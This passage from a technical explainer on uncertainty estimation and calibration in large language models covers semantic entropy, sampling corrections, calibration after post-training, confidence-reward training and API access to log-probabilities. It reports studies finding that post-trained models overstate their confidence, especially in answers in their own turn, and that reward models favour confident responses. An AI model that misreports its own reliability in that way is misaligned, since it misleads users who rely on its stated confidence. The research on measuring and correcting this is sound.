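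A single answer's probability worked better for the larger Qwen model, but repeated draws worked much better for both Llama models. All four models are small, so the table is a poor guide to current large models.

Arana and colleagues also compared their simple entropy with a version of semantic entropy that grouped the extracted answers by exact match. They found no significant difference for any of their four models and conclude that grouping by meaning adds nothing when answers are letters or numbers. However, they acknowledge that this version is functionally equivalent to their own method, so the test could hardly have found a difference.

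*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a smaller study of 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, found that semantic entropy tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.638. These results, along with the near-tie between G-NLL and semantic entropy in the earlier section, give no general reason to prefer grouping by meaning to a simpler score. Anyone who wants to group by meaning should first test it on their own model and kind of question. Differences in grading, also covered earlier, may explain part of the disagreement among the studies.

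### Sampling error

Even with perfect grouping, an entropy estimate based on a few draws can be wrong. If a model gives the same answer ten times, the estimate is zero, but the model may still have other possible answers. If the chance of a different answer is q, all ten draws agree with probability (1 − q)¹⁰. This is about 5% when q is 0.26, so at 95% confidence, ten identical answers are consistent with up to a 26% chance of a different one.

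| Identical answers | Highest chance of a different answer (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Entropy computed from the counts in a small sample is also too low on average. If two answers are equally probable, the true entropy is 1 bit. Two draws agree half the time, which gives an estimate of 0, and differ half the time, which gives 1, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits. With ten draws, the average is 0.92 bits. The bias is larger when there are many possible answers. For twenty equally probable desert animals, the true entropy is 4.32 bits, but ten draws can give an estimate of at most 3.32 bits.

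*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) borrows a remedy from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If many species in a sample appear only once, there are probably more to find. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage is one minus the share of observations whose kind appears only once. In the Australian example, only Melbourne appears once, so the estimated coverage is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

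The Chao–Shen correction multiplies each meaning's share by this coverage, 0.9, which leaves a tenth of the probability for unseen meanings. It then divides each meaning's contribution to the entropy by the chance that ten draws would include that meaning, calculated from the reduced share. This chance is 0.61 for Melbourne and nearly 1 for Canberra, so the division raises the rare meaning's contribution most. The corrected entropy is 1.53 bits, compared with 1.30 from the plain counts.

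The method fails when all ten answers differ, because the estimated coverage is then zero. In that case, McCabe and colleagues estimate the number of meanings with EigV instead of Good–Turing. Otherwise, they use the larger of the two estimates. They tested this hybrid with ten samples on five models and four datasets, taking the semantic entropy from 100 samples as the true value. It had the smallest mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. On biomedical questions, it reduced the error from between 1.64 and 2.04 with the plain count to between 0.69 and 0.83.

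The estimated number of meanings, without any entropy calculation, was also among the best scores for detecting wrong answers.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, used a Bayesian method instead. It starts from a prior belief about the probabilities of the meanings, updates the belief with each answer, and reports the expected entropy. The belief is a Dirichlet distribution, the same kind that LogTokU uses for logits. With K possible meanings, counts c₁ to c_K adding up to N, and a prior weight α for each meaning, the expected entropy in natural-log units is

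E[H] = ψ(N + Kα + 1) − Σ [(cⱼ + α) / (N + Kα)] ψ(cⱼ + α + 1)

where ψ is again the digamma function. With three possible meanings and α = 1, counts of 6, 3 and 1 give 1.32 bits. Ten identical answers give 0.68 bits instead of zero, because the formula allows for meanings that have not yet appeared.

The number of possible meanings is unknown in practice, so the full method averages over a range of values, weighted by how often each occurred in a small training set. It also uses each sampled answer's probability as a lower limit on the probability of its meaning. If one answer has a probability of 0.9 and there are three possible meanings, the entropy is at most 0.57 bits, so even one draw can be informative. The method keeps drawing answers until the remaining uncertainty about the entropy is small enough, so harder questions get more samples.

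Ciosek and colleagues report that this method needed 59% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues' method to reach the same AUROC. At that rate, it would need about six answers per question where the other method needs ten.

### Cheaper substitutes

Generating five to ten answers takes about five to ten times as much computation as generating one. In a University of Oxford announcement, Yarin Gal, the senior researcher on the 2024 paper, called this "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. Other researchers, some from Gal's group, have looked for ways to avoid the extra computation.

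Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a probe, a logistic regression that predicts from a model's hidden state whether its semantic entropy is high or low. For each training question, they drew ten answers, computed the semantic entropy and labelled it high or low, using the cut-off that made the values within each group as similar as possible. They took the hidden state from a single greedy answer. Training requires repeated draws but no correct answers. Once trained, a probe needs only one answer, or none if it uses the hidden state at the end of the question.

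The probes worked better on unfamiliar datasets than similar classifiers trained to predict correctness, but they did not match full sampling. On question answering in Li and colleagues' benchmark, however, the probes equalled or beat semantic entropy itself on all four models, with AUROCs of 0.81, 0.66, 0.65 and 0.73 in the order of the earlier table. This is possibly because a probe fitted to many questions averages out some of the noise in five-sample estimates. A classifier trained on correctness did at least as well as the probes on every model, with AUROCs of 0.81, 0.76, 0.81 and 0.74. But Li and colleagues trained and tested on questions from the same dataset, whereas Kossen and colleagues designed their probes to handle unfamiliar datasets.

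Another substitute keeps the repeated draws but skips the grouping. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, calculate a lower limit on the entropy from the probabilities p₁ to p_K of the K most probable answers:

H ≥ −log p_K − Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / p_K)

Every answer outside the top K is at most as probable as the K-th, so its surprisal is at least −log p_K. Assigning that minimum to all the remaining probability gives the formula. If the two most probable answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the entropy is at least 1.66 bits. With K = 1, the formula reduces to the surprisal of the most probable answer, which is 1 bit here. G-NLL is based on this quantity.

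In tests on five older models and two datasets of trivia and science questions, this score had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy for all ten model-dataset pairs. Its AUROC was higher than the single-answer score's for seven pairs and the same for three.

The comparison favours the new method, though. Nguyen and colleagues tuned its cut-off for each model and dataset on about 100 questions, while the rival methods used the settings recommended in their own papers. They also computed semantic entropy from ten answers found by a form of beam search designed to find varied and probable texts, rather than from random draws. Their method also needs those ten answers, so it saves the computation used to compare meanings but not the computation used to generate the answers.

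### The same wrong answer every time

These estimates can't detect an error that the model repeats in every draw. If all ten answers are "Sydney", the semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be for ten correct answers.

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. They do not claim to detect misconceptions learned from the training data, systematic reasoning errors, or falsehoods that a model produces because training rewarded them. In the announcement by the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

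*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured the failure on TruthfulQA. With five draws per question, the average semantic entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for correct ones. Both values are close to zero, and semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of only 0.58. Classifiers trained on the models' hidden states reached 0.77 to 0.92. The experiment used a sampling temperature of 0.7, which makes rare alternatives rarer and may have hidden some disagreement.

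How much this matters in practice depends on how many errors are consistent. Farquhar and colleagues infer that arbitrary errors are a main category, because semantic entropy beat their trained classifier, which could in principle detect errors of every kind. This inference assumes that the classifier was good. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, a classifier trained on hidden states beat semantic entropy by 10 to 22 points on question answering. By the same reasoning, that result would count against Farquhar and colleagues' conclusion.

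*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) offers more direct evidence from nine Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16 to 47% of hallucinated outputs, depending on the model, the correct answer had a probability of at least 0.2 at the step where the model settled on its answer. At exactly 0.2, ten draws from that step would include the correct answer at least once 89% of the time, so repeated sampling would usually reveal the conflict. The other cases can be consistent errors, but a model can also spread its probability over several wrong answers, which sampling would reveal too.

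Rewording a question can expose some errors that repeating it cannot. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls a question a "semantic illusion" if a model gets it wrong in its original wording but right in at least one equivalent wording. It uses "confabulation" only for questions that the model gets wrong in every wording without expressing uncertainty, which is nearly the opposite of Farquhar and colleagues' usage. A detection rate for "confabulations" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

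Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending their method by rewording the question, though this would not help with a misconception that produces the same wrong answer in every wording. Kossen and colleagues point out that checking answers against outside sources, such as web search results, does not rely on the model's uncertainty, and that a system can combine this with sampling.

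## Whether the probabilities match how often the model is right

Most of the scores described so far only need to rank answers from reliable to doubtful. Reading a probability of 0.8 as "right four times out of five" also requires the model to be calibrated. Pretraining encourages calibration in base models, but most people use post-trained models, whose probabilities match their accuracy much less well.

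### From image classifiers to GPT-4

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the accurate, many-layered image classifiers of the time were overconfident, with average confidence well above their accuracy. A small network design from the 1990s had been close to calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference in calibration between such classifiers and base language models to when training stops. Developers of classifiers care about the share of images labelled correctly, so they often continue training after the loss on new images has begun to rise, whereas developers of language models watch the loss and stop before it rises.

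Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. For free-text answers, they introduced a method called P(True), in which the prompt shows the model a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The probability of the token "True" serves as the confidence. Because the verdict is a single token, its probability isn't split among different wordings of the same answer. The verdicts improved when the prompt also showed other answers the model had sampled.

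OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes two calibration plots for part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The base model's points lie almost exactly on the diagonal, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE rose to 0.074.

Few developers have published such figures since. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models, which researchers can test in both their base and post-trained versions.

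### Six models before and after post-training

Post-training changes the model's parameters and introduces a chat format, in which special markers separate the user's turns from the model's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effects of these two changes by also running post-trained models without the chat format. They tested six open models on MMLU and read the confidence from the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. The table gives the ECE.

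| Model | Base | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131. The chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 0.027 of ECE, about a sixth of the total increase in ECE. The Brier score got worse for every model. In each family, the smaller model's ECE rose more than the larger one's.

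The models were then asked directly for their confidence, using P(True), a percentage, or a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". They judged each of the four options in turn, including the three wrong ones. These are the average ECEs over the six models.

| Method | Base | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
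| Scale in words | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

These figures are not directly comparable with those in the first table, because here the model rated each option separately and could give all four a high probability. In the first table, the four probabilities could not add up to more than 100%. A model that answers "90%" for every option has an ECE of 0.65, because only a quarter of the options are right. The pattern is the same, though, with the base models better calibrated by every method.

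### Confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's turn, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with the scale in words. The ECE was also higher, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively.

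Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was 135 to 243% for answers in the user's turn and 198 to 315% for answers in the model's turn. GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, was also more confident in answers in its own turn, by 8 to 22 points. If the main influence were a tendency to agree with the user, confidence would have been higher for answers in the user's turn.

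The researchers attribute the difference to the model treating an answer in its own turn as one it must have had reason to give. This is close to the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model takes its own output as evidence. However, the turn may not explain the whole difference, because the prompts for percentages also asked the model to judge "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other.

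The finding suggests that copying the model's answer into a user's turn before asking for its confidence could improve calibration. Doing so also lowered the ECE on grade-school mathematics, popular misconceptions and open-ended questions. The shift in confidence was similar for right and wrong answers, so the method mostly works by lowering confidence in general. That helps an overconfident model's calibration but does little to show which answers are wrong.

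### Calibration over meanings

To measure calibration on free text, Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning, as in semantic entropy. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group's answer was correct. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, the largest group is correct on 70% of the questions where it contains 70% of the answers.

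Nothing in pretraining mentions meanings, so it is not obvious why this should happen. The explanation extends the earlier argument about easy reductions in loss. Suppose again that a confidence of 70% should be 60%, but that it now belongs to the largest group of answers. A language model can change its probabilities only one token at a time, so to carry out the correction at the first token, it would have to use

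new probability = old probability × [(0.6 / 0.7) × g + (0.4 / 0.3) × (1 − g)]

where g is the chance that an answer starting with this token ends up in the largest group. Suppose that group is "Paris". The token "Paris" has a g of 1, so its probability falls by a seventh. "Rome" has a g of 0, so its probability rises by a third. "The" may leave the outcome as open as before, with a g of 0.7, and then its probability stays the same.

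The correction is therefore simple for a model that can already tell, before writing anything, how likely it is to give each answer. It does not need to know which answer is correct. Training should have found the correction for such a model, so the model should be calibrated. If a model can't make this prediction, a correction could still reduce the loss, but training may never find it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the corrected probabilities are easy to compute from g, but it is still an assumption that training finds such corrections.

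The theory leads to three predictions. Base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. Post-training with rewards may break this calibration because it does not use the cross-entropy loss. Chain of thought may also break it, because a model that needs to work through a problem can't predict its answer before it starts.

The researchers tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Their calibration error was not clearly related to their accuracy. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base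 model and a version fine-tuned with cross-entropy loss were better calibrated than a version trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better-rated of two responses.

To test the condition directly, the researchers added a small trainable component to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained it to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own final answers. The better the component predicted this distribution, the better calibrated the original model was. Most of the cases with poor predictions and poor calibration involved chain of thought, so the result mainly confirms the contrast between reasoning and direct answers, and is weaker evidence about differences among models that answer directly.

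The theory covers only questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

### Underconfident votes and overconfident tokens

Base models using chain of thought were underconfident on mathematics problems. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that the probability of an answer is close to 1 after a chain of thought, because the two results concern different quantities.

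In the earlier invented example, a model reached "12" in about 60% of its chains and "15" in the rest, and it gave the last token a probability of 0.99 either way. Suppose a test contains only such questions and the more frequent answer is always correct.

| Source of the confidence | Confidence | Answer graded | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 0.60 | most frequent answer | 100% |
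| Share of votes | 0.60 | answer from one random chain | 60% |
| Last token of one chain | 0.99 | answer from that chain | 60% |

Nakkiran and colleagues measured the case in the first row. On grade-school problems, the most frequent answer was almost always right, but often only a modest majority or plurality of the chains reached it, so the vote share understated how likely that answer was to be right. In the second row, the same vote share exactly matches the chance that a single chain succeeds. The third row uses the answer's log-probability, read after one chain, and is overconfident by 39 points.

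When confidence was measured by how often sampled answers agreed, post-trained models using chain of thought were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on competition-level ones. If the most frequent answer is often wrong, strong agreement among the samples means the model is overconfident.

### Why rewards concentrate probability

A model minimizes cross-entropy loss by matching its probabilities to the frequencies of the answers, but a reward for correct answers has a different optimum. Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of questions where one answer is right 70% of the time and the only alternative is right 30% of the time. If the model gives the first answer with probability p, its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest when p = 1.

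| Probability of the favoured answer | Expected reward | Cross-entropy loss (bits) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 2.00 | 0.08 |

The reward increases all the way to p = 1. Each update increases the gap between the two logits in proportion to 0.4 × p × (1 − p), which shrinks as p approaches 1 but stays positive. The model gets more answers right because it stops sampling the worse one, but its probability no longer reflects that the favoured answer is wrong 30% of the time.

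Some training methods add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best distribution is then each answer's starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled, where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1 and a difference of 0.4 in expected reward, this multiplies odds of 70 to 30 by e⁴, or about 55, and still raises the favoured answer's probability to 0.992.

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this loss of entropy in practice. Without countermeasures, the average entropy of the model's tokens fell sharply early in training, and test scores levelled off as entropy neared zero. The scores followed the curve R = −a exp(H) + b, where R is the score, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each case. The curve reaches its maximum, b − a, at zero entropy. In the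 random-digit test described earlier, OLMo 3's entropy fell by more than half over the whole of post-training.

Miscalibration has a second cause when the reward comes from people's preferences. Developers usually train a separate reward model on people's choices between responses, then use it to score the language model's output. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues, who found that such reward models tend to score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct. They also cite Xiao and colleagues, who attribute miscalibration to "preference collapse", in which the model concentrates on the preferred response and neglects other answers that may be right.

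van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, measured the effect of further training with an outside reward model. On grade-school mathematics, the ECE rose from 0.429 to 0.512 for a Qwen 2.5 model and from 0.122 to 0.178 for Gemma 2. Accuracy fell too, by 6.9 and 3.1 points, and an overconfident model's ECE rises when its accuracy falls, even if its confidence stays the same. This could explain most of the increase for Qwen and about half of it for Gemma.

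Rewards are not the only cause of miscalibration. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 after each stage of post-training, using the average token probability of an answer as the model's confidence. On trivia questions, the ECE was already 0.163 after fine-tuning with cross-entropy loss. It rose to 0.196 after preference training and 0.212 after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory allows for miscalibration at the first stage if the fine-tuning examples differ from the test questions, but the two studies also measured confidence differently.

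### Temperature scaling

The oldest repair, which Guo and colleagues popularised, leaves the model as it is and divides its logits by a fitted temperature τ:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / [exp(z₁/τ) + … + exp(zₙ/τ)]

One chooses the temperature τ that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on a set of questions with known answers. Suppose a model always gives its preferred answer 0.95 and the only alternative 0.05, but is right 80% of the time. The gap between the logits is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and a probability of 0.8 requires a gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so the best temperature is 2.94/1.39 = 2.1. Dividing the logits by this temperature keeps the answers in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change.

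Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of a model trained on human feedback. Newer results are less encouraging when the test questions differ from those used to fit the temperature. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four preference-trained models on a mixture of multiple-choice exams. They fitted the temperature on either similar exam questions or Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses. The table gives the ECE.

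| Model | No scaling | Temperature from Alpaca | Temperature from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Tulu), 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna, 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

Temperature scaling worked well for all four models with similar questions, but with Alpaca it left two of them worse calibrated than they were without scaling. A single temperature can correct only one degree of overconfidence, and the degree varies with the subject. In Tan and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1's unscaled ECE was 0.17 on one set of trivia questions and 0.45 on questions people had typed into Google. A temperature that suits the first set is therefore too low for the second.

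Jin and colleagues propose to counteract the loss of entropy during training instead. Their method, CALM, adjusts each vocabulary token's logit separately. One part of the training sets the adjustments to raise the entropy on unlabelled questions, while another keeps the model's parameters suited to predicting the correct responses. Training with CALM on Alpaca reduced the ECE on the exams to between 0.038 and 0.105. Accuracy hardly changed for Vicuna and OLMo 2, but it fell by 2.4 points for Llama and 8.2 points for Mistral.

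### Borrowing the base model's probabilities

Base models are usually better calibrated than post-trained ones, so Tan and colleagues use them to score the post-trained model's answers. In the simpler version of their method, BaseCal, the post-trained model writes the answer, and the base model computes a probability for each token in it. The average of these probabilities is the confidence. This version needs no labelled answers but requires running a second model.

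The other version avoids most of that computation. It trains a linear map to approximate the base model's hidden state from the post-trained model's last hidden state for the same text. The base model's output layer then converts this approximation into probabilities. Here is the ECE for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

| Questions | Own probabilities | Scored by base model | Linear map | Temperature scaling |
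|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Natural Questions | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| WebQuestions | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| SQuAD | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| MMLU | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Across three models and all five datasets, scoring with the base model reduced ECE by 56% compared with using the post-trained models' own probabilities. The linear map did nearly as well, with an average ECE of 0.186 compared with 0.164 for the base model. Post-training doesn't erase the information needed for calibration, since a linear map can recover much of it from the hidden state.

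Tan and colleagues also trained the map on one dataset and tested it on another. On average, its ECE was practically the same as when they trained and tested it on the same dataset (better by 0.0005). The ECE of temperature scaling, which they fitted with labelled answers, was worse by 0.0886 on a different dataset.

A method can transfer well and still be poorly calibrated. On three of the five datasets in the table, the base model's scores remained overconfident by about 0.2 to 0.3, and temperature scaling with labels from the dataset being tested did much better. An average of token probabilities also need not equal the chance of being right, because predictable extra words raise the average, just as they lower perplexity. BaseCal needs the base model's parameters, so users of closed models can't apply it. It seems most useful for someone who has an open model but no labelled questions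 of the relevant kind.

### Rewards for stated confidence

A third approach is to train the model to write down a confidence and to include that figure in the reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer and gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier score. With z for the program's verdict and q for the stated confidence, their method, RLCR, uses

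reward = z − (q − z)²

A right answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 earns a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with a confidence of 0.9 and −0.01 with a confidence of 0.1. This reward doesn't encourage the model to choose a certainly wrong answer and state a confidence of zero. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, which gives an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

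Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With the logarithmic score, the expected reward at the best confidence is p, the probability that the answer is right, minus the entropy of the outcome in natural-log units. An answer with an even chance of being right therefore earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded rule, suitably weighted, avoids this problem.

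Qwen2.5-7B was trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. After ordinary RLVR, accuracy was 63.0%, the ECE was 0.37 and the AUROC was 0.50. The ECE equals the error rate, as it does when a model gives 100% confidence to every answer. After RLCR, accuracy was 62.1%, the ECE was 0.03 and the AUROC was 0.69. A separate classifier trained to predict the RLVR model's mistakes did almost as well on these questions, with an ECE of 0.07, but it needs a second large model.

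*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) and *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) repeat the comparison with other models trained on mathematics. The table combines the three studies. "Familiar" means questions like those used in training, and "unfamiliar" means other subjects, such as science exams and trivia. The last two models are from Cohere, and their unfamiliar figures are averages over three datasets.

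| Model | Trained on | RLVR, familiar | RLVR, unfamiliar | RLCR, familiar | RLCR, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | mathematics | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3, 8B | mathematics | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Llama (R1-distilled), 8B | mathematics | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Command R7B | mathematics | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
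| North Mini Code, 30B | mathematics | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

RLCR had a lower ECE than RLVR in every comparison, but its ECE never fell below 0.20 on unfamiliar questions, even where it was nearly perfect on familiar ones. RLCR usually reduced accuracy on familiar questions by about two points or less, though the Llama model lost seven. All these results concern confidence figures that the models wrote, not their token probabilities.

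Lee and Lee have the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. When the answer is right, their reward penalises the squared difference between the two confidences. When it is wrong, the reward penalises confidence in both. On unfamiliar questions, this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen2.5, from 0.22 to 0.17 for Qwen3, and from 0.28 to 0.19 for the Llama model.

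CALIBER, the method of Finlay and colleagues, trains a model to give one confidence before reasoning and another after answering, because the two should estimate different things. Before reasoning, the model has only the question to go on, so the training target is the share of its attempts at that question that succeed. After answering, the target is whether that particular answer is right. The vote share and the probability after a single chain differ in the same way.

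On familiar mathematics, the second confidence had an ECE of 0.028 with the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.022 with the 30-billion-parameter one. The table shows the results on unfamiliar questions.

| Questions | Share right, 7B | RLCR, 7B | CALIBER, 7B | Share right, 30B | RLCR, 30B | CALIBER, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 38% | 0.149 | 0.093 | 58% | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.161 | 0.082 | 57% | 0.144 | 0.111 |
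| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5% | 0.546 | 0.296 | 5% | 0.437 | 0.399 |

*Share right* refers to the CALIBER models. To test whether the choice of targets mattered, the researchers also trained a version with the two targets swapped. On familiar mathematics, the swapped version of the smaller model was slightly better calibrated (an ECE of 0.024 against 0.028). On all three unfamiliar datasets, swapping worsened both models' calibration, raising the 30-billion-parameter model's ECE on GPQA from 0.025 to 0.143.

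Reasoning changed the stated confidence only a little. On unfamiliar questions, the smaller model's stated confidence rose by an average of 5 points between the first and second statements when its answer was right, and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

A good result on familiar questions can mislead. Under one of the rival methods in this study, the 30-billion-parameter model stated its confidence only before reasoning. On mathematics, its ECE was 0.023 but its AUROC was 0.508, so it had learned little more than to state its average accuracy, about 83%. On SimpleQA, it was right 5% of the time with an ECE of 0.756, which corresponds to an average stated confidence of about 80%. CALIBER lowered that average to about 45%, still roughly nine times the share of answers that were right.

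## Passing the uncertainty on to the reader

A calibrated probability helps a reader only if the answer reflects it or the system acts on it. A system can display the probabilities, have the model describe its uncertainty in words, or revise or withhold a doubtful answer. Some of these options require log-probabilities, which the companies that run the leading models increasingly keep private.

### Access to log-probabilities in late 2026

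OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces, describes an option to return the log-probability of each output token and of up to 20 alternatives per position. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove this option from their requests unless they turn reasoning off. Reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so their users get no log-probabilities. The guide does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra.

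Requests for token probabilities can fail even when they are permitted. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer found that GPT-5.1 returned several alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error if the request was for more than one. GPT-5.4 later returned 20 alternatives, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* showed developers how to use log-probabilities with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a Google reference page describes them as useful for analysing a model's confidence. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that the feature no longer worked with those two models. A reply confirmed that the 3.x models do not return log-probabilities and said this was intended. Gemini 2.5 is still running, but in September 2026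 Google limited access through the Gemini API to people already using the model (Google, 2026).

Anthropic lets developers call Claude with software written for OpenAI's models. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page warns that the interface silently ignores most unsupported settings, and a 2025 version lists the setting that requests log-probabilities as ignored. A program that requests them would get an ordinary answer and no error message.

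| Models | Log-probabilities | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | yes, up to 20 alternatives | reasoning turned off |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | no | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | existing users, on the Gemini API |
| Gemini 3.x | no | |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | no | |
| Open models on the user's own computer | yes, whole vocabulary | |

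The companies give few reasons, and OpenAI's guide gives none. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, LossFunctionary asked about the same gap in a newer Google interface. A reply said that Google had removed alternative candidates so that developers get "the single best answer". The newer interface is now the default, according to The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents*.

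Security was the reason for some earlier restrictions. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) exploited the softmax bottleneck described earlier. An outsider who collects enough logits can calculate the hidden state's size and reconstruct the output layer, up to a change of coordinates. The researchers did this for two small OpenAI models for under $20, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

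For models that reason, the loss is smaller than it looks, because the probability of an answer after a finished chain of thought is weak evidence of whether another chain would have reached the same answer. Developers can still sample a model repeatedly, but this has become less convenient. OpenAI notes that newer models reject the setting that requests several answers at once, and Google tells developers moving to Gemini 4 to remove the equivalent setting, along with temperature, top-p and top-k. Each answer therefore needs its own request and is sampled at whatever settings the company has chosen.

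### Highlighting improbable tokens

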